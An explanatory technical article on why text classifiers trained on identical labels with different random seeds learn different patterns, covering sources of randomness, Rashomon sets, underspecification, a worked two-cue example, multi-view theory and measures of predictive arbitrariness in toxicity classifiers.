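# Why classifiers trained on the same labels learn different patterns under different random seeds

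## How a classifier is trained on human labels and what the random seed changes

A text classifier is a program that labels pieces of text, for instance marking an online comment as "toxic" or "not toxic". Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. The learning process is partly random, and a single number, the random seed, determines the random choices. Training the same model on the same examples with different seeds usually produces classifiers with almost the same accuracy, but they may disagree about particular texts and rely on different patterns. A pattern here means the features of the text that a model's output depends on and the way the model combines them.

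### From annotators' judgements to a trained model

A developer collects texts and asks annotators to choose a label for each one, normally with written instructions. Several people often label the same text, and they do not always agree. Most training methods expect one label per text, so the developer merges the judgements into an aggregated label, usually by majority vote. A comment that three of five annotators found toxic then enters the training data with the same "toxic" label as a comment that all five did.

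Developers usually build a text classifier from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned much about language by predicting missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. They add a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a text into a score for each label. They then fine-tune the whole network, which means training it further on the labelled examples. Much of the research on seeds uses BERT, which Google released in 2018, or its close relative RoBERTa.

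Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, compares the model's scores with the labels, and moves the weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ, mₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after step t, Bₜ for the batch, L for the loss (the measure of error), ∇L for its gradient, η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and mₜ for the dropout mask. Dropout is a common precaution against memorising the training data. At every step, it switches off a random share of the network's internal signals, often a tenth, and the mask marks which ones.

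Three parts of this equation depend on chance. The starting point θ₀ includes random initial weights for the new output layer, the batches depend on a random shuffle of the examples, and the program draws a new random dropout mask at every step. The random numbers come from a generator that computes a long sequence from a starting value, called the random seed. The same seed gives the same initial weights, example order and dropout masks.

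Most studies use one seed for the initial weights, data order and dropout masks, so changing it changes all three. When a paper refers to "different initialisations", it therefore often means that all three differed, not only the weights. What the seed covers also depends on the code. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports that its seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling. All three runs in each group therefore saw the examples in the same order, and the published spread left out variation from data order.

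Most papers that address the effects of randomness don't examine them closely. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) collected 415 such papers and found that 254 of them only acknowledge the problem.

### Varying one source at a time

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the effects of two of the three sources of randomness, the initial weights and the data order. They used the large version of BERT, in which only 2,048 of the 340 million weights, those in the output layer, start at random. They set the initial weights with one seed and the data order with another, then trained a model for every pair of seeds. With 25 seeds of each kind on each of three small datasets and 15 of each kind on a larger one, this took 2,100 runs.

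On one of the small datasets, where the task is to recognise paraphrases, the scores of all the runs had a standard deviation of 0.061. The standard deviation averaged 0.058 when the initial weights were fixed and only the data order varied, and 0.059 when the order was fixed and only the weights varied. Dodge and colleagues concluded that the two sources contribute comparably, and the results on the other datasets support this. However, fixing either source removed only a tenth or less of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), whereas it would have removed about half if the two sources acted separately and equally. Most of the variance must come from particular pairings of weights and order, since initial weights that do well with one order may do badly with another, or from dropout, which the design did not separate out.

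Some seeds were still better on average. One set of initial weights came first on two of the four tasks, second on another and third on the last. The paper's significance tests compare the best seed with the worst, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are, but such a consistent ranking is hard to attribute to chance.

Part of the spread on the small datasets came from failed runs, which performed about as well as always guessing the most frequent label. This still happens. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa with ten seeds per task. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, accuracy averaged 74.7% with a standard deviation of 15.7 points, and with some seeds the model gave every input the same label. A developer will notice a failure like that and train again, but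 differences between successful runs are harder to deal with.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, studied successful runs. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, 100 times for each source of randomness. One of their measures was pairwise disagreement, the average share of inputs that two models label differently. Varying only the initial weights produced 10.7% disagreement, varying only the data order 10.6%, and varying everything 10.7%. Small irregularities in graphics-card software's arithmetic, which no seed controls, produced 10.5% by themselves. Disagreement was still 10.6% when Summers and Dinneen held everything fixed except a single weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows.

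They also followed one such pair of runs through training. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second, and 10.42 after the third. By the end, both models were at about 90%. In the update equation above, each step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so a tiny difference changes the next gradient, which changes the weights a little more. Any source of randomness that changes the weights at all will start this process, which is why all the sources have similar effects. In linear models, which have no hidden layer, the one-bit change altered none of the test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

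The one-bit result probably does not hold for a typical fine-tuned BERT. Summers and Dinneen trained their networks from scratch, and Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated the result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to some point, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both copies with identical data order and no other randomness. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the two runs diverge, but the same change later did not. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although stability varied a lot between tasks and more pretraining sometimes reduced it. However, an ordinary change of seed is a much bigger disturbance than one bit,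 and Kwok and colleagues found that larger changes make even stable networks diverge.

Studies that try to rank the sources have contradicted one another. Jordan lists several: Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the data order made no difference while fixing the initial weights reduced disagreement, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues found that data order mattered more. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, blame inconsistencies of this kind on interactions between the sources, and they designed a method to take the interactions into account. To study data order, for example, they fix every other factor at some random setting, vary the order ten times, and compute the standard deviation of the scores. They repeat this for 100 settings of the other factors and average the results, which gives a number c. They also compute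 the mean score within each of the 100 settings. The standard deviation of those means, m, captures what the other factors do. The importance of data order is then

(c − m) / g

where g is the standard deviation over 1,000 runs in which everything varies. A score above zero means that the factor outweighs all the others combined.

Pecher and colleagues applied this to BERT and RoBERTa with 1,000 labelled texts per run. On datasets with two labels, data order scored 0.25 on average and initial weights scored 0.19. On datasets with more labels, data order scored below zero for both models, and initial weights scored below zero for BERT. Across all the datasets, the choice of which texts to label (0.34) and how the data was split into training and test sets (0.52) scored higher than either.

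For BERT on a sentiment dataset, data order scored 0.45 and initial weights 0.33, which implies that each outweighs everything else. That would be impossible if their effects simply added up. The scores are possible because c includes the effects of data order in combination with other factors, while averaging largely removes those combined effects from m. The scores are therefore better evidence that the sources interact than of how the sources rank.

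More recent measurements are consistent with this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much a language model's final loss varies when the initial weights, the data order or both vary, though with only five models per condition. *The FID Lottery* (2026) does the same for image generators, which have a third source of randomness in the noise added to images during training. Varying only the initial weights reproduced 67% of the full spread, varying only the data order 51%, and varying only the noise 77%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, which matches the general finding that the effects of the sources overlap.

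| Study | What the numbers measure | Only initial weights vary | Only data order varies | All studied sources vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | Standard deviation of score, paraphrase task | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| Summers and Dinneen | Pairwise disagreement, image classifier | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | Standard deviation of loss, language model | 0.0076 | 0.0072 | 0.0082 |
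| *The FID Lottery* | Standard deviation of image-quality score | 0.294 | 0.221 | 0.438 |

*The FID Lottery*, the newest of these papers, disagrees with Summers and Dinneen about hardware noise. It fixed every seed, leaving only hardware noise, and concluded that this noise does not drive the spread. Whether hardware noise matters seems to depend on the model and the measure.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

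A developer who downloads BERT gets the product of one pretraining run and cannot change the random seed used in that run. Most experiments vary the fine-tuning seed, which governs the later training on labelled examples.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the base version of BERT 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task. They then compared how often two classifiers agreed when they shared a pretrained model and when they did not. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On test examples drawn in the same way as the training data (in-distribution), pairs with a shared pretrained model agreed 93.6% of the time and other pairs 90.1%. The gap was wider on out-of-distribution examples, which come from a different source than the training data. These examples were from the part of a challenge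 set called HANS on which a common shortcut, judging by the words that the two sentences share, gives the wrong answer. Agreement there was 88.3% with a shared pretrained model and 81.9% without, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

Classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model disagree on 6.4% of the ordinary examples, and changing the pretraining seed raises this to 9.9%. On the HANS examples, disagreement rises from 11.7% to 18.1%. In both cases, roughly two thirds of the disagreement occurs even without changing the pretraining seed. The fine-tuning seed alone can also change results on tests like HANS a great deal, as a well-known set of 100 BERT models shows.

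In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On new examples of that kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each. The fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except in models near the borderline between good and bad generalization.

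The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the last experiment differed from ordinary fine-tuning. Its fine-tuning seed changed only the data order, whereas for an ordinary BERT classifier the seed also sets the initial weights of the output layer. The task was also synthetic, and success was measured on a kind of input absent from the fine-tuning data. The experiment therefore does not establish that the pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed for classifiers of real text. Yang and Park also recombined the initial weights of ten pretraining runs with the data orders of the others. A run's original score did not predict how well its weights would do with other orders, or how well its order would do with other weights. A good score depended on the particular combination of weights and order, much as in the fine-tuning results of Dodge and colleagues.

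*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten pretraining runs of language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had consistent accuracy on multiple-choice tests, apart from two runs at the largest size whose loss spiked during training. Their agreement on individual answers was only moderate, settling at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such models give to upcoming words. Across seeds, these probabilities first become more similar, then diverge sharply. They slowly converge again later in training in larger models but never do in smaller ones, so size may reduce the differences between seeds. There is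 little evidence on very large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare because of the cost of fine-tuning such models, and its own comparison used three seeds.

### Four things that can vary

"The results vary with the seed" can mean four different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Suppose models A and B each label the same ten comments as toxic or not, and each gets eight right. A is wrong about comments 3 and 7, and B is wrong about comments 5 and 9. They have the same accuracy but disagree on four of the ten comments. A website that uses A will treat the author of comment 5 correctly, but one that uses B will not. In general, two models that choose between two labels with the same error rate e can disagree on any share of the texts from 0 to 2e.

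Accuracy, the first thing that can vary, often varies less than it seems to. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times and found a standard deviation in test accuracy of about 0.15 percentage points. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by just 0.02 points, so the "lucky" seeds were lucky mainly with respect to those particular images. The errors on different images were nearly independent of one another, like separate tosses of biased coins. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, and there are n images, independence implies that the variance of accuracy is

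(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 measured in the actual runs. But Jordan found that runs differed in real quality when he fine-tuned the large version of BERT, and also when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

Single predictions can vary a lot between runs while accuracy barely changes, because independent errors cancel out in the average. Only 36% of Jordan's runs classified one test image correctly. The same happens with text. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 92%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, but two runs still disagreed on 4% of the question pairs on average.

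Explanations of the models' predictions can also vary. An attribution method gives each word a score that estimates how much it contributed to a prediction. Models A and B might both classify a comment as toxic, but the highest-scoring word might be an insult for A and the name of an ethnic group for B. This may reflect a real difference between the models, or it may come from the attribution method, since its scores are only estimates.

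Two models can also differ in the pattern they learn. If A depends mostly on swear words and B mostly on whether the comment addresses someone as "you", they will give nearly the same labels on a test set where abusive comments nearly always contain both. They will disagree on "that was a damn good film", but counting errors on the original test set would not reveal this. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found such differences in a controlled setting, where the initial weights and the data order affected out-of-distribution behavior about equally and did not change in-distribution accuracy. Conversely, two models with practically the same pattern can disagree about a text close to the boundary between the labels. A difference in accuracy implies a difference in predictions, but few other inferences between accuracy, predictions and patterns are safe. Theorists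 call the set of all models whose error is close to that of a reference model the Rashomon set, and it may contain models with many different patterns.

These distinctions matter more when labels are subjective, meaning that competent annotators can reasonably disagree about them. Examples include "toxic", "opinionated", and "better" in comparisons of two chatbot answers, which developers use to train reward models. When two models disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat, someone can check the photograph, but when they disagree about whether a comment is toxic, there may be no standard other than the annotators' judgements. The majority vote may already have hidden that the annotators were split.

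Most of the experiments above used tasks with fairly settled answers. *Persuasion Index* (2026) used more subjective ones, fine-tuning RoBERTa with ten seeds on datasets about persuasion. On one dataset, accuracy was steady across seeds, with a mean of 0.510 and a standard deviation of 0.022. Recall, the share of positive examples that the model finds, varied much more, with a mean of 0.590 and a standard deviation of 0.256, and one run found no positive examples. The low accuracy makes this weak evidence about what models learn from subjective labels, since a model that has learned little can easily label nearly every example positive under one seed and almost none under another.

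## Theory: why the same labels leave several patterns open

Labelled examples specify the right answers for certain texts, but not which features of the texts a model should use to reach them. If several patterns fit the examples equally well, the labels don't determine which one the model learns. The random seed partly determines it, and in simple cases a short calculation shows exactly how.

### The Rashomon set

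Breiman (2001) pointed out that many different models often fit the same dataset with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. His simplest example is picking the best 5 of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many of them typically come within 1% of the lowest error, but each leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

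The Rashomon set makes this idea precise. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε }

Here F is the set of all models of some kind, such as every possible setting of BERT's weights. Z is a randomly drawn labelled example, L is the loss, and E is the average over all possible examples. A model in F belongs to the set being defined if its average loss exceeds that of the reference model f_ref by at most ε. Since nobody can average over every possible example, Fisher and colleagues also define an empirical version, which uses the average loss on the available data.

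They then measure how much each model in the set relies on a given input variable. They scramble the variable so that it carries no information about the label, and divide the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means its loss doubles when the variable is scrambled. The lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set show how little and how much a good model can depend on that variable.

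Fisher and colleagues could compute this range for linear models, but they describe computing it for neural networks as an open problem. The usual substitute is to retrain with different seeds and examine the resulting models. This gives only a sample of the Rashomon set, and probably a skewed one, because training may reach some members often and others never. Even if ten retrained models all rely on the same words, other equally good models may rely on different ones.

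Definitions of the set vary. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, allows any combination of performance measures in place of the loss. It classes the random seed as an arbitrary choice because a developer can learn its effect only by training the model. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) uses a fixed limit on the training loss instead of a margin above a reference model. This choice affects whether noisier labels appear to enlarge or shrink the set.

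Two models in a Rashomon set can agree on every text that a developer has. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) therefore distinguishes "predictive multiplicity", where equally accurate models give conflicting predictions, from "procedural multiplicity", where equally accurate models reach their predictions in different ways.

### Underspecification

Whether retraining produces different models depends on how the developer trains and selects them, as well as on the size of the Rashomon set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) therefore applies the term "underspecification" to the whole pipeline, defined as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source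 as the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the average duration of an infection. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.45 with a D of 4 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 94% of the population will have caught the disease by the end of the epidemic, and the second about 73%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the starting value of the fit determined which version they got.

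*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021), a later comment on Breiman's essay, treats underspecification as the Rashomon Effect under another name. The two still differ in practice, because a developer can remove underspecification by changing the training procedure without shrinking the Rashomon set, which depends on the kind of model, the data and the margin.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose that every toxic comment in a training set contains a swear word and addresses someone as "you", and that every other comment does neither. Let x₁ be 1 if a comment contains a swear word and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 or 0 depending on whether it contains "you". The label y is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. A linear model computes the score

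f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and labels the comment toxic if the score is above 0.5. Training minimises half the average squared error. If half the comments are toxic, this loss is

L = ¼ (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

because the score of a non-toxic comment is always exactly 0, and the score of a toxic one is w₁ + w₂. The gradient has the same value for both weights:

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂w₂ = ½ (w₁ + w₂ − 1)

Every step of gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to w₁ as to w₂. The sum of the weights moves towards 1, where the loss is zero, but their difference never changes. If d is the difference w₁ − w₂ at the start, training ends at

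w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2

The table shows two runs with a learning rate of 0.5. Seed A happens to start at a difference of +0.6 and seed B at −0.6.

| Step | Weights (w₁, w₂), seed A | Weights (w₁, w₂), seed B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.300, −0.300) | (−0.300, 0.300) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.550, −0.050) | (−0.050, 0.550) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.675, 0.075) | (0.075, 0.675) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.738, 0.138) | (0.138, 0.738) | 0.875 |
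| Limit | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, and they would do equally well on a test set from the same source. But they give different labels to the earlier example "that was a damn good film", which contains only the first cue. Model A scores it 0.8 and labels it toxic, while model B scores it 0.2 and labels it non-toxic. More training would not change either model, because the gradient is zero once the sum reaches 1.

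With a perfect model as the reference and a margin of 0.01, the Rashomon set consists of all the models whose weights add up to between 0.8 and 1.2. These models form an endless strip in the plane of possible weights. The strip includes models A and B, and a model with weights of 5 and −4, which treats "you" as strong evidence that a comment is harmless. Gradient descent from small initial weights will never reach that last model.

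More generally, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that when gradient descent on a linear model with a loss like squared error reaches a minimum, it is the minimum closest to the initial weights. In the example, the closest point to (0.3, −0.3) on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is (0.8, 0.2). The same holds when each step uses only a random subset of the examples, so shuffling the comments differently would not change where the runs end. In the fine-tuned networks that Dodge and colleagues studied, by contrast, the data order mattered about as much as the initial weights.

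Weight decay, a common addition to training, removes the difference. It adds a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, where λ sets its strength. At each step, the difference between the weights now shrinks:

d ← (1 − ηλ) d

Nothing in the data counteracts this, so the difference goes to zero whatever its starting value. In both runs, each of the two weights ends at 1/(2(1 + λ)). If λ is 0.01, each weight is about 0.495, and both models label the film comment non-toxic by a small margin.

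The models agree because the penalty favours spreading weight evenly; the data still contain no evidence about comments with only one cue. Agreement can also take a long time. With a learning rate of 0.5, the sum of the weights settles within about ten steps, but the difference between them shrinks by just 0.5% per step, and the two models keep giving the film comment opposite labels for about 820 steps. A developer who stopped when the training error levelled off would still get two different classifiers.

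The lasso penalty leaves the tie in place, because it penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the same for (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and every other split with no negative weight. Breheny, a statistician at the University of Iowa, points out in lecture notes that lasso solutions are not always unique and that the answer may then depend on the order in which the program goes through the features. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined the two penalties, which encourages strongly correlated variables to enter or leave the model together.

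### When the starting point stops mattering

The squared-error loss in the example is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. It can still have more than one best model, because the bottom of the valley can be flat, as it is along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Weight decay makes the loss strictly convex, so the surface curves upward in every direction and has only one lowest point.

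The same applies to logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. With weight decay it has exactly one solution, and training reaches it from any seed if it runs long enough. Two such models trained on the same examples can differ only if one of them stopped training early. The Rashomon set still contains many models that are nearly as good, but the training procedure returns the same member every time.

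Logistic regression without weight decay behaves differently from both cases above. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some linear rule labels every training example correctly. The logistic loss then approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so the weights keep growing. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the direction of the weights (the proportions between them) converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that this limit is the same for any initial weights and any sufficiently small learning rate.

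The two cues show this if each is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, so that toxic comments are (1, 1) and the others are (−1, −1). Both weights again receive the same gradient, so their difference stays at +0.6 or −0.6. But their sum now grows without limit, so the difference shrinks relative to the sum. When the sum is 2, model A's weights are 1.3 and 0.7, a ratio of 1.86. When the sum is 10, they are 5.3 and 4.7, a ratio of 1.13. The ratio approaches 1 as the sum grows.

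This is only partly reassuring, because convergence is extremely slow. Soudry and colleagues showed that the remaining discrepancy in direction shrinks only logarithmically with the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting sum of 0, the sum in the example reaches 5 after about 760 steps but needs about 110,000 to reach 10.

The film comment is now (1, −1), so its score is w₁ − w₂, the difference that never changes. The two models will disagree about it forever because it lies exactly on the limiting boundary, where even a tiny remnant of the initial weights decides the label. They will eventually agree on any comment that is even slightly off the boundary. If the second cue could take intermediate values and a comment were (1, −0.5), they would agree once w₁ + w₂ passed 1.8.

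### Deep networks and the multi-view theory

A network with hidden layers has a non-convex loss, which may have many separate minima. A model that is linear in its weights can approximate a very wide network. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that gradient descent on such a model converges to the perfect fit to the training data that is closest to the initial weights. But the approximation treats the network's internal features as fixed, while real networks develop features as they train.

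*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposes a theory in which the seed determines which features a network develops. The theory starts from the observation that a program can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, which Allen-Zhu and Li call "views". Most photographs of cars show all of these views, but some lack one or more, such as a picture taken from the front that hides the wheels.

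Their simplest version has two classes with two views each: v₁ and v₂ for the first class, v₃ and v₄ for the second. In each class, 80% of the examples contain both views, 10% contain only the first and 10% only the second. Each example also contains a faint trace of one of the other class's views.

At the start of training, the random weights make some hidden units respond slightly more to one view than to the other. This difference comes from the seed, and training amplifies it. In the networks that the theory covers, a unit's output is proportional to the fourth power of its response while the response is small, so the gradient that strengthens the response is proportional to its cube. A unit with twice the response gets eight times the gradient. As a rough illustration, suppose the strongest response to v₁ starts at 0.10 and the strongest response to v₂ at 0.08, and each grows at a rate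 proportional to its cube. By the time the first becomes large, the second has only risen to about 0.13. The gap widens, unlike the gap between the two weights in the linear example, which stayed the same.

A network that has learned v₁ and, say, v₃ already correctly classifies all the training examples with both views and half of those with only one, which together make up 90% of the training set. The gradient from an example shrinks as the network gives less probability to the wrong label, so the gradient from these examples soon becomes negligible. Most of the pressure to learn v₂ and v₄ then disappears.

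The remaining 10% of examples, which contain only v₂ or only v₄, still produce a gradient, but there are too few of them for the network to learn the missing views. Instead, the network memorises these examples using the random noise in each one. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but accuracy on new examples is 90% because memorisation doesn't help classify them.

Another seed may lead to v₂ and v₄. That network is also 90% accurate, but it misclassifies a different 10% of the examples. The two networks therefore disagree on 20% of examples, the maximum for that error rate. A third network that learned v₁ and v₄ would disagree with each of the first two on 10%. All three have the same accuracy because examples that lack one view are as common as examples that lack the other.

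Allen-Zhu and Li's formal theorem covers a two-layer network and a large number of classes, k, with two views each. A share μ of the examples have only one strong view. They prove that, with high probability, the trained network fits all the training data and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. For nearly every class, it learns one view and not the other, and the initial weights alone determine which. With 100 classes, there are about 100 separate choices and up to 2^100 possible combinations, all with nearly the same test error. Even if one view is consistently stronger in the data, the initial weights may still lead the network to learn the weaker one.

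Weight decay made the seed irrelevant in the linear example, but Allen-Zhu and Li note that their result still holds with weight decay, provided it is not too strong. They contrast this with convex training, where the same kind of penalty leaves a single minimum and the seed makes no difference.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with image classifiers fit the theory fairly well. Ten networks trained with different seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, had a mean accuracy of 81.51% and a standard deviation of only 0.16 points. Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, a plain-language account of the work, reports the same figures. Heat maps for another ten networks showed that they used different parts of the same car pictures. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained new networks on only an eighth of the output channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. For one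 large architecture, accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 80.1%, so the information needed to recognise most of the images must have been present several times over.

They also trained a network to match the averaged outputs of ten others, which together cover more of the views, instead of the labels. This raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% with the same architecture. A single network can evidently learn more features than it does when trained on ordinary labels.

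It is uncertain how far this carries over to text classifiers. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes the multi-view idea as a hypothesis about natural datasets, particularly in image classification. The theorem assumes that the model is trained from scratch and that every step uses all the examples, so data order has no effect. It also assumes noise-free labels, but toxicity labels are noisy. A fine-tuned BERT starts with features learned in pretraining, which may well include some for insults and for "you". If so, the seed would mainly affect which existing features the classifier relies on, and the linear example might describe this case better.

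Still, the multi-view account explains how seeds can lead to different patterns even when some comments contain only one of the two cues. In the linear example, even a few such comments would give the loss a single minimum, so every seed would lead to the same solution. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, a deep network can be trained on such examples, label all of them correctly, and still not learn the second cue.

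### Different weights can give the same function

It is tempting to test whether two networks have learned different patterns by comparing their weights. This does not work directly, because networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same thing. A network with one hidden layer of m units computes a sum of the form

f(x) = a₁σ(u₁·x) + a₂σ(u₂·x) + … + aₘσ(uₘ·x)

where uᵣ stands for the incoming weights of unit r, aᵣ for its outgoing weight, and σ for the activation function. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. If two units swap places, each taking its incoming and outgoing weights along, the list of weights changes but the output for every possible text stays the same. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer with just ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements.

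Two networks can learn the same pattern with their hidden units in a different order. In one network, the first hidden unit might respond to swear words and the second to "you", while in the other the roles are reversed. Comparing the weights position by position would make the networks seem to have little in common. The two linear models, with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), have learned different patterns, because each weight belongs to a particular cue in the input and there are no hidden units to rearrange. Swapping the weights changes the label of the film comment.

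Counting distinct weight settings can also overstate the number of different solutions, because some may be rearrangements of one another. Breiman reported that each of his 32 minima "gave a different picture" of the data, which suggests that they were more than rearrangements. The problem is most serious for networks trained from different random initial weights, because hidden units in the same position may have different roles. Classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with all their hidden units in the same places, so their weights are easier to compare. Even then, models with different weights compute different functions only if their outputs differ for some text.

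## Counting conflicting predictions across retrained models

To measure how much the seed affects individual predictions, researchers train a classifier many times with different seeds, run every version on the same texts, and count the conflicting predictions. They mostly use two measures, arbitrariness and pairwise disagreement, and one can be four times as large as the other for the same set of models.

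### The two measures

Suppose a developer has M retrained models and n test texts. Arbitrariness is the share of texts on which at least two of the models disagree:

A = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[at least two models give text i different labels]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that disagree about a text, averaged over all the texts:

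D = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ, where dᵢ = (pairs that disagree about text i) / (all pairs)

M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs. If there are two labels and k of the models give text i the less common one, then k(M − k) pairs disagree, so

dᵢ = 2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1))

If four of five models label a comment toxic, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree and dᵢ is 0.4. If the models split three to two, 6 pairs disagree and dᵢ is 0.6. Both comments count equally toward arbitrariness, as one conflict each.

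D is the chance that a randomly chosen text gets a different label when a developer swaps one randomly chosen model for another. A is the share of texts whose label depends on which of the M models the developer uses.

### Toxicity classifiers that differ only in their seed

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to two popular toxicity classifiers. The first is a version of RoBERTa with 355 million weights. They fine-tuned it 40 times on 4,601 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-generated statements about social groups. They changed only the seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. They compared the 40 resulting models with a published model trained on the same collection and discarded five that performed too poorly by a statistical criterion, leaving 35.

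The second classifier is the base version of RoBERTa, with 124 million weights. They fine-tuned it 20 times on 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw collection and kept 16 models. The later conference version of the paper gives 18, and a few of its other figures differ slightly from the preprint's.

They tested the models on new ToxiGen texts and on three other collections. DynaHate contains texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, Social Bias Frames contains mostly implied insults, and HateExplain contains posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The table shows the conference version's results.

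| Test texts | ToxiGen models: arbitrariness | ToxiGen models: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw models: arbitrariness | Jigsaw models: pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 35.7% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateExplain | 31.9% | 8.0% | 29.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

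About a third of the texts received conflicting labels from the 35 ToxiGen models. The exact cut-off for keeping a model hardly matters, since including all 40 models raises arbitrariness on DynaHate only from 34.1% to 35.1%.

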